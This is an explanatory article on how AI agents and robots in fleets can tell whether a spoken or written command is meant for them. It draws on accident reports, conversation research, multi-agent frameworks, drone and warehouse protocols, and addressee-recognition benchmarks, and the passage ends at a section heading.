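# How AI agents in fleets should decide whether a command addresses them

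## What it means for a command to address an agent

AI agents and robots often work in fleets, groups whose members can receive commands from the same people or over the same channel. A command meant for one member can reach all of them, and each then has to work out whether the command addresses it. People mostly do this without noticing, but machines need a rule for it, including for cases where they cannot tell.

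Suppose a supervisor standing among twelve delivery robots in a warehouse says "Stop!" and, a few seconds later, "Take that to bay 4." Every robot's microphone picks up both commands. "Stop!" is a stop order, a command to end, pause or not begin an activity. "Take that to bay 4" is an action order, a command to begin, change or resume one.

If all twelve robots on a floor obey every command they hear, "Stop!" halts all of them and eleven deliveries run late, though the supervisor perhaps only wanted to keep one robot off a colleague's foot. "Take that to bay 4" sends all twelve after one parcel. One robot gets it, and the others block the aisle or abandon their own jobs and arrive at bay 4 with nothing. If each robot instead assumes that the supervisor meant another one, none of them obeys, so the colleague's foot is run over and the parcel is not delivered.

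These failures result from two errors, false acceptances and missed commands. An addressee is an agent that the speaker intends to carry out a command, and a bystander agent is one that receives a command intended for others. A false acceptance happens when a bystander agent treats a command as its own. A missed command happens when an addressee takes the command to be someone else's. One sentence can cause both errors. For example, a supervisor points out a parcel for robot 7 to take, but robot 3 drives off with it and robot 7 carries on with its round.

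People miss commands in this way too. On March 22, 2026, a passenger jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway, and both pilots died. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened. Seven emergency vehicles were waiting to cross, and the lead truck, Truck 1, asked for permission on behalf of "Truck 1 and company". Eight seconds after agreeing, the controller gave a taxiing instruction to another airplane and immediately afterwards told Truck 1 to stop. The truck was then about 400 feet from the runway and moving slowly, but it sped up. When the controller repeated the order eight seconds later, the truck was doing 29 mph and was just over 100 feet from the runway.

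The firefighter operating the truck's water turret before the LaGuardia collision told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency but did not know whom it was for. He understood only when he heard the words again with "Truck 1" in front of them, and by then the truck was on the runway. Funk (2026), in *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision*, quotes the controller's call as "Stop, stop, stop, stop. Truck 1. Stop, stop, stop, stop." The name came after the first four stops, and anyone who heard them had just heard the controller talking to an airplane. It is unclear how much this mattered. The turret operator was not driving, the preliminary report does not establish how much time was lost to the confusion, and other things had already gone wrong, starting with the clearance to cross.

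The opposite error spoiled a product demonstration at Meta's Connect conference in September 2025. A chef on Meta's campus, wearing the company's smart glasses, said "Hey Meta, start Live AI" to switch on an assistant that follows what the wearer is doing. According to TechRadar's *We DDoS'd ourselves*, Meta's technology chief Andrew Bosworth later explained that the phrase had started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. The venue's speakers had broadcast the chef's words, according to UploadVR's *Meta explains why Connect 2025 keynote live demos failed*. Meta had also routed the campus's Live AI traffic to a development server to protect the demonstration. One pair of glasses starting by mistake would have caused no trouble, but so many starting at once overloaded the server.

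### Hearing a command and being its addressee

Every pair of glasses in that building received the command, but the chef was addressing only one. The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay "Footing", first published in 1979, distinguishes between hearing and being addressed in human conversation. Goffman started from the view, according to the International Society for Conversation Analysis' *Footing* entry, that "speaker" and "hearer" are too general to capture how people take part in a conversation. As Goodwin (2004) summarises in *Participation*, he divided hearers into ratified hearers, who have a recognised place in the conversation, and unratified hearers, such as bystanders and eavesdroppers. He further divided ratified hearers into those the speaker addresses and those the speaker does not.

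The psychologists Herbert Clark and Thomas Carlson applied this to speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as ordering or promising. In "Hearers and speech acts" (1982) they argued that someone who gives an order in company both orders the addressee to act and informs everyone else in the conversation that the addressee has that order. A bystander agent in a fleet therefore should not simply discard what it hears. If the supervisor sends robot 7 to bay 4, the other eleven robots have no parcel to carry, but they have learned that robot 7 is about to cross the aisle.

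Clark (1996), in *Using language*, gives the roles their usual names through a small scene. Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog. Barbara is the addressee. Connie, who belongs to the conversation but does not have to answer, is a side participant. Damon, who happens to be standing near, is an overhearer, and overhearers have "no rights or responsibilities" in the exchange. It falls to Alan to make sure that both women can see which of them should answer. (Clark keeps the word "bystander" for overhearers who are openly present. A bystander agent in a fleet can be in Connie's position as well as Damon's. Eleven robots that work for the same supervisor look more like Connie; a cleaning robot from another company that rolls past looks like Damon.)

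Clark also divides listening into layers, a division that applies well to machines. A listener attends to the sounds, identifies the words, and may also be the respondent, who has to recognise what the speaker wants and answer it. In ordinary conversation the addressee does all of this at once, whereas a court reporter identifies the words without responding. A robot with good speech recognition is like the court reporter by default. It can transcribe "Take that to bay 4" perfectly and still have no information about who should go.

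Someone can also receive a message without being addressed by it when they are passing it on. When Clark dictates a letter to his secretary Annie and says "I'll see you Saturday", "you" means Ed, who will get the letter. A software agent that relays commands to other agents is in Annie's position. A broadcast, which is delivered to every agent in a group, may also be meant for only some of them. Who should act on it depends on the sender's intention, not on who received it.

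An overhearing agent is also at a disadvantage because speakers shape what they say around what they share with particular listeners. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, treat this habit as essential to understanding phrases like "the door". Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had a "director" talk one partner through arranging a set of odd figures. The director's long descriptions shrank to short labels as the pair got used to each other. The director then repeated the task with a second partner, and kept using the short labels if that person had sat in on the first round as a silent side participant. Otherwise, the director's descriptions became less efficient, even when the new partner had heard the whole first conversation and seen the figures.

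The experiment measured what speakers do when talking to other people, so it applies only loosely to robots. Still, it suggests caution about "Take that to bay 4". The supervisor chose the short label "that" for a listener who already knows which parcel is in question, and a robot that has merely recorded the audio cannot assume the supervisor chose the word with it in mind.

### Four kinds of address

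A command can pick out its addressees in four ways. "Naming" in the table includes pointing and looking.

| Kind of address | What the supervisor might say | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| One named agent | "Robot 7, take that to bay 4" | Robot 7 |
| A chosen group | "Everyone in aisle 3, stop" | Each robot in aisle 3 |
| Any one agent | "Somebody take that to bay 4" | Exactly one robot, whichever it is |
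| All agents | "Everybody stop" | All twelve |

The supervisor's words fit several rows. A bare "Stop!" could be for one robot, for the cluster near the door or for the whole floor. "Take that to bay 4" could be for one particular robot or for any of them, but hardly for all twelve, since there is only one parcel.

When a command addresses a group, each agent has to know whether it belongs to that group. "Truck 1 and company" covered seven vehicles at LaGuardia because six others were travelling with Truck 1 at the time. The stop order named only Truck 1. Read literally, it left the other six with permission to cross a runway on which an airplane was landing. The driver of Truck 7, another vehicle in the group, told the NTSB that she saw the airplane and called "stop stop stop" over the radio herself. By her account, the call did not name any vehicle.

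An any-one order is an action order that exactly one agent should carry out, whichever it is. *On the part of ratified participants* (Dynel, 2014) describes a similar case in conversation, where a turn invites an answer from any hearer. Dynel calls this equipotentiality, a term she traces to Clark and Carlson. In one of her examples from the television series *House*, Dr House walks in, looks at nobody and asks his team of three who electrocuted his patient. Two of them answer. Duplicate answers are harmless in conversation, but two robots reaching for the same parcel could cause damage. An any-one order also does not quite fit the definition of an addressee, because the supervisor has no particular robot in mind. All twelve are eligible, and one becomes the addressee by taking the job.

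Address can also change in the middle of a turn. A moment after that question, House asks the whole team what they can learn from the patient's seizure, turns round, sees Dr Chase leaning on the desk House is searching and says "Move." Only the look makes it plain that the command is just for Chase. The supervisor's two commands may work the same way, with "Stop!" addressing everybody and "Take that to bay 4" addressing only one. A look can also mislead. In another scene Dynel discusses, House looks at Dr Foreman and says "Do it" about hiring a new colleague. Foreman starts to reply, and House tells him that he was talking to Chase and had looked at Foreman only to annoy him. Dynel uses scripted dialogue because characters' intentions are easier to read than those of real speakers. Her scenes help distinguish the cases but don't show how often people get them wrong.

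### Questions that are easy to confuse with address

An agent that receives a command needs to know four things: whether the command addresses it, whether the person giving it may command the agent (authority), what that person wants (content), and how much of the agent's work the command covers. For a stop order, the fourth is its reach, the set of agents and tasks that the order halts.

Suppose a visitor shouts "Robot 5, stop that!" as robot 5 reverses down an aisle, beeping, with three more deliveries in its queue. The command clearly addresses robot 5, but its authority is doubtful because the robot does not work for visitors. Its content is also unclear, since "that" might mean the reversing or the beeping. So is its reach, which might be limited to this trip or include the three deliveries, or even a second robot that is following the first. Standards for emergency-stop buttons require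 designers to define a button's reach in advance, but nobody has done this for a shout. In software, a command's reach can extend well past the addressee, because the agent that receives it may have started a dozen others to do parts of its task.

Separating the questions of meaning, authority and address helps explain why a command failed and what would have prevented the failure. The turret operator at LaGuardia knew what "stop" meant and expressed no doubt about the tower's right to say it, but he didn't know it was addressed to him. At Meta's conference, the chef was not addressing the other glasses and had no authority over them, since other people were wearing them. Checking that the voice each pair picked up was its wearer's would probably have prevented most of the false acceptances, because the glasses would have rejected commands from anyone without authority over them. The same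 check would not help in the warehouse, where one supervisor has authority over all twelve robots and they differ only in whether a command is addressed to them.

### A proposal and two rivals

Sometimes an agent can't tell from the words, the channel and the scene whether a command addresses it. One proposal is that it should then assume that a stop order includes it and that an action order does not. Under this rule, all twelve robots halt when they hear a bare "Stop!", but none of them moves on "Take that to bay 4" until something singles one out.

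The proposal is easier to compare with its rivals in terms of a threshold. An agent obeys a command if the probability that the command addresses it is above the threshold. The proposal sets a low threshold for stop orders and a high one for action orders. Suppose robot 4 puts the probability at 30 percent for both the stop order and the action order. It then halts on "Stop!" and ignores the order about the parcel.

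Another approach applies one rule to all commands. Robot 4 would ignore both orders under a single threshold of 50 percent and obey both under a threshold of 20 percent. Mention gating, a strict version used in shared chats, lets an agent respond only when somebody names it or replies to it, whatever the message asks for. With a single rule, people who work with the fleet have only that rule to remember, and the agents never have to sort commands into stops and actions.

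The other rival rule ignores the distinction between stops and actions and considers how much harm obeying would do in the case at hand, and whether the agent could undo it. The agent has to set a new threshold for each command by weighing the harm of a false acceptance against the harm of a missed command. This rule often agrees with the proposal, since halting often does less harm than a delivery to the wrong place. They differ on unusual orders. "Switch your lamps on" is an action order that does almost no harm and takes a second to reverse, so robot 4 would obey it at 30 percent under the rival rule but not under the proposal. If "Stop!" reaches robot 4 when it is halfway through a closing fire door, it halts there under the proposal, but under the rival rule it might clear the doorway first.

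## Naming the recipient in the message

A threshold matters only when an agent is unsure whether a command addresses it. If the supervisor says "Robot 7, take that to bay 4", robot 7 can put the probability near 100 percent and robot 4 can put its own near zero, so any sensible threshold gives the same answer. The decision is even easier for software agents, because a message between programs can identify its recipient in a separate field. The receiving agent can then compare that name or number with its own instead of interpreting a sentence.

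Naming the recipient doesn't remove all doubt. People name agents they are only talking about ("Robot 7 is blocking the aisle again"), pick the wrong name or give no name at all, so the system needs a rule for these cases.

### Checking for a mention

OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar accounts, uses mention gating by default. *Groups*, part of its documentation, sets out the checks a group message has to pass. Suppose Priya, an engineer, writes "Can someone restart the test server?" in a Telegram group that the agent can see.

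OpenClaw first checks the group policy. "Disabled" blocks all group messages, "open" allows messages from every group, and "allowlist", the default, allows them only from listed groups. OpenClaw then checks the sender. If Priya isn't on the list of people who may trigger the agent, her messages in the group can't trigger it, although by default the agent may still see them later as quoted text or chat history.

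If Priya and the group both pass, OpenClaw looks for a mention. Her question names nobody, so the agent does not respond, but the software stores the message as context. When she adds "@openclaw can you do it?", that message becomes a request, and the agent can look back at the first to find out what "it" is.

The sequence checks the sender's authority separately from whether the message addresses the agent. The visitor who shouted "Robot 5, stop that!" would fail the sender check even though the shout named the robot. An agent that stores a message not addressed to it is in the same position as Connie, Clark's side participant.

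A reply to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention if the app shows the agent which message the reply belongs to, as apps such as Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and Discord do. Priya can answer the agent's "Shall I restart it now?" with just "Yes". In an app without this feature, the same "Yes" would look like a remark to the group, and the agent would miss it.

OpenClaw detects names in two ways. Some apps mark a mention when the sender tags an account, which is reliable evidence that the sender picked that account. Otherwise, OpenClaw searches the text for patterns, which can match messages not addressed to the agent. One of the documentation's sample patterns matches "ops bot" anywhere in a message, regardless of capitalization. It would match "The ops bot was slow yesterday", which is about the agent but not addressed to it, and "Dev ops bot, restart the server", which is addressed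 to a different agent. Administrators can switch the patterns off in particular chats while leaving tags working.

On WhatsApp, a tag doesn't show whether a friend is addressing the agent or its owner, because both use the owner's account.

Mention gating makes false acceptances rare but causes more missed commands. That tradeoff suits a chat assistant, since a person who forgot the tag can send another message, but it would be a bad one for a robot about to run over someone's foot. OpenClaw partly allows for this by letting an owner turn the gate off for a group and have the agent treat chatter that doesn't mention it as quiet background, while commands and requests to abort still count as requests.

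### Answering without a mention

Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for Slack workspaces, can respond without being mentioned. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* describes how its behaviour depends on where somebody writes. Claude always answers a direct message, because nobody else could be the addressee. In a thread it has already joined, it receives every further reply without another tag. In the main channel, it judges whether an unaddressed message warrants a reply, for instance because it can answer a question or pick up a task. Priya's question about the test server might therefore get an answer without a tag, but tagging Claude ensures that it does.

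The thread rule relies on a conversation keeping the same participants, so it will sometimes be wrong, as when two colleagues in the thread start discussing lunch. The channel rule depends on the model's judgement, so it risks more false acceptances than mention gating does. Anthropic gives users several ways to reduce them. Anyone in a thread can tell Claude to respond there only when tagged, and a similar instruction can cover the whole channel. Members can usually also remove Claude from the channel. If a channel stops giving Claude anything to respond to, Claude turns off unprompted replies there until somebody tags it again.

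A tag does not always work. If Priya forgets it and edits her message to add it, Claude doesn't respond. The edited message looks correctly addressed, so she may wait a while before suspecting a problem. Anthropic advises deleting the message and sending a new one. Tags also fail where Claude is off, which is always the case in channels shared with another company and the default in channels that include guest accounts.

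### When the screen supplies the address

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can run as a team in which one session, the lead, starts others as teammates. The feature is experimental and off by default. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead gives each teammate a name, and each agent's mailbox is a file on disk with the agent's name in its path. Agents address messages to each other by name. To reach everyone, an agent must send each recipient a separate message. If the software can't write to the recipient's mailbox, the sender gets an error.

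When each agent has its own mailbox, it never has to decide whether a message from another agent addresses it, because messages for others go to their mailboxes. Work that any agent on the team may pick up goes on a shared task list. But the person at the keyboard usually doesn't type a name, so the software has to infer the addressee from what is on the screen and the kind of input the person typed.

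Suppose the user has opened the transcript of a teammate called "tester". Plain text and skills, which are saved sets of instructions, go to tester. Pressing Escape interrupts tester's current turn. Built-in commands, which begin with a slash, go to the lead. Of these, "/compact" shortens the lead's conversation to a summary, "/clear" empties it, and "/rewind" returns it to an earlier point. Claude Code asks the user to confirm before it runs any of these three from tester's transcript.

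Without that step, the mistake could easily happen when tester has spent an hour on a dead end and the user types "/clear" to give it a fresh start. The lead would make a false acceptance and lose the conversation in which it planned the whole job, while tester would miss the command and continue with its dead end. The user, still looking at tester's transcript, might not notice either error for some time.

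Two other commands, "/model" and "/fast", change the lead's settings. They don't run from a teammate's transcript, and the software shows a notice with the reason. A teammate's model is fixed from the start, so a user who types "/model" while viewing tester's transcript probably wants to change tester's model, which the software can't do.

These safeguards fit the rival harm-weighing approach better than the proposal. Claude Code asks for confirmation where a misdirected command could damage the lead's conversation, without first sorting commands into stops and actions. Asking works there because a user is at the keyboard and nothing gets worse while it waits for an answer. A robot rolling towards a person can't safely wait.

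### Letting a selector or a subscription decide

A system can also spare agents from guessing whether a message is for them by having a model choose who responds. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* describes a group chat that works this way in AutoGen, the company's framework for building teams of language-model agents. The model reads the conversation and each agent's name and description, then picks one agent to go next. That agent's reply goes to all the others, and the model picks again.

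In Microsoft's example, a planning agent splits a question about basketball statistics into tasks and writes an agent's name, such as "WebSearchAgent", in front of each. The web search agent gets its turn because the selector has read the plan and picked it, not because the name itself delivers the task. A vague description could lead the selector to the wrong agent, so Microsoft recommends meaningful names and descriptions. Developers who want more control can replace the model's choice with a fixed rule, such as returning the turn to the planning agent after any other agent has spoken.

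The selector can also fail to name a valid agent. It gets three attempts by default, according to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* reference. After that, the turn goes to the previous speaker if one is available, and otherwise to the first agent on the list, whether or not that agent suits the task.

AutoGen now receives fixes but no new features, VentureBeat reported in *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. Its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, keeps the same basic arrangement. As Microsoft's *Group Chat Orchestration* describes, a central orchestrator decides which agent speaks next, and every agent sees the full conversation.

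MetaGPT, an open-source framework from the company DeepWisdom, has no selector of this kind. DeepWisdom's *Agent Communication* shows a message format with a "send_to" field that defaults to everyone. Each message also records which action produced it, and agents subscribe to particular actions. In the worked example, agent A splits a requirement into ten subtasks and publishes each one without naming a recipient. Agent B receives them because it subscribes to agent A's action.

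A subscription is in effect an address that the receiver writes in advance. Agent A doesn't need to know who does the subtasks, so a developer can replace agent B without changing agent A. But agent A also can't tell how many agents are listening. If the developer adds a second worker with the same subscription to share the load, each subtask could reach both workers, and they might do all ten twice. AutoGen also sends every reply to everyone, but it avoids this duplication because only the selected agent takes a turn.

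### Numbers and topics for robots

Drones commonly use a protocol called MAVLink, which writes the address as numbers. In the terms of MAVLink's *Routing*, each vehicle or ground station is a "system" with a number from 1 to 255, and each part of it, such as the autopilot or a camera, is a "component" with a number of its own. A message can carry a target system and a target component. A camera on drone 3 acts on a message in any of these cases:

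- the target system is 0 or missing, which means everybody;
- the target system is 3 and the target component is 0 or missing, which means everything on drone 3;
- both numbers match the camera's own.

Some drones also relay messages for others. A relay forwards a broadcast over every link that hasn't yet carried it, but it forwards an addressed message only over links on which it has already heard from the target. If it has never heard from drone 9, it won't forward a message addressed to drone 9, even though the number is correct.

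Warehouse and factory robots can use VDA 5050, an interface that the German car industry association VDA developed with the engineering association VDMA. The current specification, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), uses MQTT, a system in which senders publish messages to named topics and receivers subscribe to the topics they need. The suggested topic path includes the robot's manufacturer and serial number, so an order for the robot with manufacturer "KIT" and serial number "0001" goes to "vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/order". A robot with another serial number subscribes to a different path.

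The specification lists no topic for the whole fleet, so the central fleet control has to publish twelve messages to halt twelve robots through this interface. The robots also never receive an any-one order, because the fleet control assigns the work. For example, when somebody asks for a parcel at bay 4, the fleet control picks robot 7 and sends the order only to that robot.

A message sent to the correct path may still not arrive. VDA prescribes best-effort delivery for orders and for actions a robot should carry out at once, so MQTT won't resend a message lost on the wireless network. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives on to the last point the fleet control has released.

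### How an explicit address can still go wrong

Many systems guard against two agents having the same name. AutoGen requires unique names, and AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, raises an error if a developer puts two agents called "assistant" in one group chat. MAVLink has no such automatic check. People assign its numbers by hand, and an autopilot's default is usually 1, according to MAVLink. Two new drones whose owner never changed the setting could both obey a command for drone 1.

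Claude Code sessions that a user starts separately can also message each other by name. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, if the user gives a session a name that another live session already has, the older session keeps the name and the newer one gets a variant of it. Two sessions can still end up with the same name, for instance when one runs an earlier version of the software. If the user then mentions the shared name, Claude asks which session they mean before sending anything.

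Unique names can still be similar, and renaming a newcomer to a variant of an existing name makes this more likely. A uniqueness check can't catch a user who picks the wrong one of two sessions with near-identical names, since both names are valid. Speech makes this worse. A misspelled typed name usually matches nobody, and the system can report that. But a speech recogniser choosing among twelve robots may return the closest match, and "five" and "nine" sound similar in a noisy warehouse. If it picks wrongly, robot 9 carries out robot 5's command, and nothing in the message shows the mistake.

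Addresses also go out of date. When a user resumes an earlier Claude Code session, its teammates don't come back with it, and Anthropic warns that the lead may try to message agents that no longer exist. In Slack, a channel-wide instruction to respond only when tagged doesn't remove Claude from threads it had already joined, so replies there still reach it. Group addresses are especially prone to this because somebody has to work out who belongs to the group. If the sender writes to each member separately, it chooses the recipients when it sends the order, so a robot that enters aisle 3 a second later never receives "Everyone in aisle 3, stop". If the sender broadcasts the order instead, that robot can still be included, as long as it received the message and keeps checking its own position.

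When the sender gives no address at all, the outcome depends on a default that the sender may never have seen.

| System | How a sender can give an address | What happens without one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A tag, a name or a reply | The agent stores the message and stays silent |
| Claude Tag | A tag, a direct message or a thread it has joined | Claude judges whether to reply |
| Claude Code teams | A teammate's name | Typed text goes to the teammate on screen, built-in commands to the lead |
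| AutoGen group chat | A name in the text, which the selector may follow | The selector chooses; if it fails, the previous speaker or the first agent gets the turn |
| MetaGPT | The "send_to" field | The message is open to all, and subscriptions decide who picks it up |
| MAVLink | A system number and a component number | Every system and component acts on it |
| VDA 5050 | The robot's own topic | No robot receives it |

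These defaults range from nobody to everybody, and most don't depend on what the message asks for. Under the proposal, they would. MAVLink's rule suits the proposal for stop orders, because a pause command with no target pauses every drone in range, including any the operator had forgotten about. The same rule is dangerous for action orders, because a take-off command with no target addresses the whole fleet. A programmer can send one by accident, since zero is a common starting value for an unset number, and the receiving drones can't distinguish that mistake from a deliberate order to everyone. A safer format for action orders would reject an empty address and require the sender to write "all".

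Senders also broadcast on purpose when they want one agent but don't know which. When Priya asks "Can someone restart the test server?" and three agents in the chat can do it, the server may restart three times. Claude Code's rule of one message per recipient makes such broadcasts harder to send, but it also slows down commands meant for several agents. A lead that wants five teammates to stop has to write to each of them, and the fifth keeps working until its message arrives.

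## Inferring the addressee from words, gaze and context

People often leave out a name because they expect the listener to know who is meant. Jin, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn*, sorted the lines in two collections of television dialogue by how each line referred to its addressee. In 71 percent of the Chinese lines and 79 percent of the English ones, the wording contained no explicit clue to who was being addressed.

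A supervisor who looks at robot 7 and says "Take that to bay 4" has given an ordinary command. Mention gating would miss it, while MAVLink's rule for an empty address would set all twelve robots moving. To do better, each robot has to use the supervisor's words and gaze, and what is happening around them, to estimate whether it is the addressee.

### Cues and how they mislead

| Cue | What might suggest robot 7 | How it can mislead |
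|---|---|---|
| Wording | The supervisor says "the one with the red crate", and robot 7 has a red crate | The supervisor is describing robot 7 to somebody else |
| Who spoke last | Robot 7 has just announced that it is free | The supervisor didn't hear the announcement |
| The task in hand | Robot 7 is standing beside a parcel for bay 4 | The supervisor thinks robot 3 is still standing there |
| Gaze | The supervisor's eyes are on robot 7 | The supervisor is checking the parcel on its tray |
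| Head direction | The supervisor's head points towards robot 7 | Robots 6 and 8 are in almost the same direction |
| Distance | Robot 7 is the closest | The supervisor is calling to a robot across the floor |

Wording misleads most when a command mentions someone other than its addressee. All four language models that Jin and colleagues tested did worst on such lines. If an operator tells robot 3, "Robot 7 is in your way, go round it", the command names only robot 7.

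Assistants that take part in meetings already use the last speaker and the topic as cues. *Speak for Me* (2026) gives instructions for one such language model. The model first checks names in the conversation against a list of its own aliases instead of guessing whether they refer to it. It then identifies the topic at three scales: the broad theme, the last four or five substantive remarks, and the last one or two. If somebody has just asked an open question, the latest remarks get more weight. If the model spoke last and the floor is open, it stays silent unless there is an explicit cue to speak.

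An assistant in a meeting can easily talk too much, so silence is a sensible default. Among robots, however, the one that has just spoken is often the one being addressed. If robot 7 has just asked "What next?", the supervisor's next command is probably the answer, and so is meant for robot 7.

People also change how they stand and speak when they address a machine. *Everything Counts* (2025) analyses recordings of two people, Tom and Ana, talking with a robot in French. When Tom spoke to the robot, he looked at it and leaned towards it, and Ana stayed quiet. They lowered their voices when they spoke to each other, which kept the robot from responding. Loudness could therefore help a robot separate commands from human conversation. It would help less in telling which robot is being addressed, because when a supervisor speaks up for robot 7, the other eleven also hear the words more clearly.

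Combining cues is an old idea. *Deep Learning Based Multi-modal Addressee Recognition in Visual Scenes with Utterances* (2018) warned that gaze and head pose might not be enough to identify the addressee in many social situations, and reported better results from a model that used both images and wording.

### How well language models follow a group conversation

An early baseline for language models comes from TEIDAN, a collection of recorded three-person conversations. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, took five Japanese discussions about which city should replace Tokyo as the capital. They labelled each of the 387 turns with the person the speaker had picked to talk next, or with "nobody in particular". Speakers picked a person in only 75 turns, about 20 percent.

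The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a transcript of each turn and the five turns before it. The model chose the right label 80.9 percent of the time, while always answering "nobody in particular" would have scored 80.6 percent.

GPT-4o did worse than its overall score on the 75 turns addressed to a particular person. It identified the right person on only nine of them, and on 60 it answered that the speaker had picked nobody. In a fleet, those 60 would be missed commands. In one case, a speaker remarked that two districts of Nagoya were slightly separated, addressing a participant who had been about to recommend Nagoya. GPT-4o failed to identify that participant as the addressee, though the other people at the table probably could.

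Inoue and colleagues then added software estimates of where the speaker was looking in the last second of the turn. With these estimates, GPT-4o found the right person on 12 turns instead of nine. But it also picked somebody on 33 turns that were open to anyone, up from eight, and its overall score fell to 75.2 percent. The experiment can't show whether the model used gaze badly or the gaze estimates were poor.

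TEIDAN has since grown to 69 sessions and nearly ten hours, and now includes English (Mori, Inoue and colleagues, 2026, *TEIDAN*). The English speakers' turns averaged 4.65 seconds, and the Japanese speakers' averaged 2.95 seconds. The English speakers were strangers and the Japanese speakers worked in the same laboratory, so the gap may have little to do with language. Either way, an agent that learned its timing from one group could misjudge another.

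Newer models do somewhat better, but not reliably. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of four-person design meetings in English. For each utterance, a model had to choose one participant, the group or nobody as the addressee. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received video and sound as well as the transcript, was right on 55.7 percent of 4,051 utterances. Always answering "the group" scored 47.6 percent. A much simpler classifier, trained for the task on details such as sentence length and the use of "you", scored 56.4 percent.

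People found the task hard too. On a subset of 347 utterances, twelve volunteers averaged 66.6 percent and Gemini scored 61.4 percent. The volunteers were not native speakers of English and judged strangers' meetings from recordings, so colleagues in the room would probably do better.

On that subset, Fukuda and colleagues also removed Gemini's inputs to see which ones mattered:

- Without the earlier conversation, its score fell from 61.4 to 38.3 percent.
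- Without sound and video, it fell only to 59.6 percent.
- With written labels showing where the speaker was looking, it rose to 64.1 percent, although the model already had the video.

The conversation history was therefore the most useful cue, and the pictures added little. An agent that joins a channel halfway through, or a robot that has just come into earshot, lacks that history.

Scores are much higher when researchers leave out the unclear cases. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (Mori, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that scored above 0.9 out of 1 at predicting the next speaker, but only on turns where a single next speaker was identifiable. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and there seem to be no published results on these tasks for the strongest models of late 2026.

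### When the speaker faces someone else

Since written gaze labels helped Gemini, a designer might measure which way the speaker is facing and describe it to the language model in words. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, tested this with LOOKAWAY, a set of 40 scripted sessions in a virtual room, each with two simulated people and one AI agent. There, the software can measure exactly which way everybody faces, and the experimenters can deliberately make a speaker face the wrong listener.

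Each session has 30 turns, for 1,200 in all. In each session, six turns are clearly for the agent, sixteen are clearly for the other person, and eight are deliberately ambiguous, such as "What are the most critical success factors for this project?" A program chose the addressee of every turn in advance, and a language model wrote the words. The speaker faces the addressee on 200 of the 320 ambiguous turns and the other listener on 120.

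The researchers tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen3.6, Mistral Small 3.2 and Nemotron 3. On each turn, a model either responded or stayed silent. Five conditions varied how much information the model received about the two people and whether it received the direction they faced. The models made 18,000 decisions in total.

On the clear turns, Qwen was right 99.5 percent of the time and Mistral 98.6 percent. Nemotron responded to every turn meant for it, but also to 61.9 percent of the turns clearly meant for the other person. It often responded even to lines that named the other person, such as "Fair enough, Robin, let's lock down those milestones." Nemotron would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only whether it answered when spoken to. The researchers left it out of the rest of the analysis.

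The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the model had the speaker's profile. Guessing would be correct on 50 percent of the ambiguous turns. The pattern was similar when the model also had the other person's profile.

| What the model knew | Qwen, speaker facing the addressee | Qwen, speaker facing the other listener | Mistral, speaker facing the addressee | Mistral, speaker facing the other listener |
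|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 56.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Also where each person faced | 99.5 | 9.2 | 96.5 | 11.7 |
| Also that direction is sometimes wrong | 96.0 | 15.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Also to prefer the conversation if the two conflict | 91.5 | 18.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

One added line per turn, such as "Tom 4.6m, looking at you", almost determined the decision. Warning Qwen that people sometimes look away from their addressee made only a modest difference.

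Despite the 9.2 percent, following the speaker's direction was a reasonable choice, because the wording was ambiguous by design. Four human annotators who read a sample of these turns without directions scored 54.5 percent, about the same as guessing. Across all 320 ambiguous turns, following the direction raised Qwen's correct decisions from 178 to 210. The total stayed at 210 with the milder warning and fell to 205 with the stronger one, because Qwen lost about as many turns where the direction was right as it gained where the direction was wrong.

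Given the direction, Qwen also missed fewer of the turns meant for it, 15.2 percent instead of 35.5 percent over all 1,200 turns. But 13.5 percent of its responses were to turns meant for the other person, up from 2.3 percent. A robot with the same change in errors would miss fewer commands but accept more commands meant for someone else, which may be acceptable for stop orders but not for action orders.

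LOOKAWAY has several limits. A language model wrote the conversations, the directions were exact, and there were only two possible listeners. The agents also knew how far away each person stood, but Al-Ratrout and colleagues didn't vary or analyse distance as a cue. The three models had 24 to 33 billion parameters, were compressed enough to fit on one graphics card, and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the meeting study by Fukuda and colleagues, another Qwen model scored five percentage points lower with reasoning off, so larger models that reason may weigh direction more carefully. They still couldn't identify the addressee when neither the words nor the direction indicates who it is.

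How often the two conflict also matters. The experimenters made the speaker face the wrong listener on more than a third of the ambiguous turns, but note that such conflicts are rare in natural recordings. They may be more common in a warehouse, where people look at parcels, shelves and hazards while they talk.

Head direction is also imprecise. In a live demonstration of the same idea, the software treated anything within 22 degrees of the direction a user faced as a possible target and chose the one nearest the centre. At four metres, that area is more than three metres wide, so a row of parked robots would fit inside it, and a small turn of the head would change which one the software chose. People can select a robot by looking at it on purpose, but a passing glance is weaker evidence that they are addressing it.

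### Reading the speaker's face and posture

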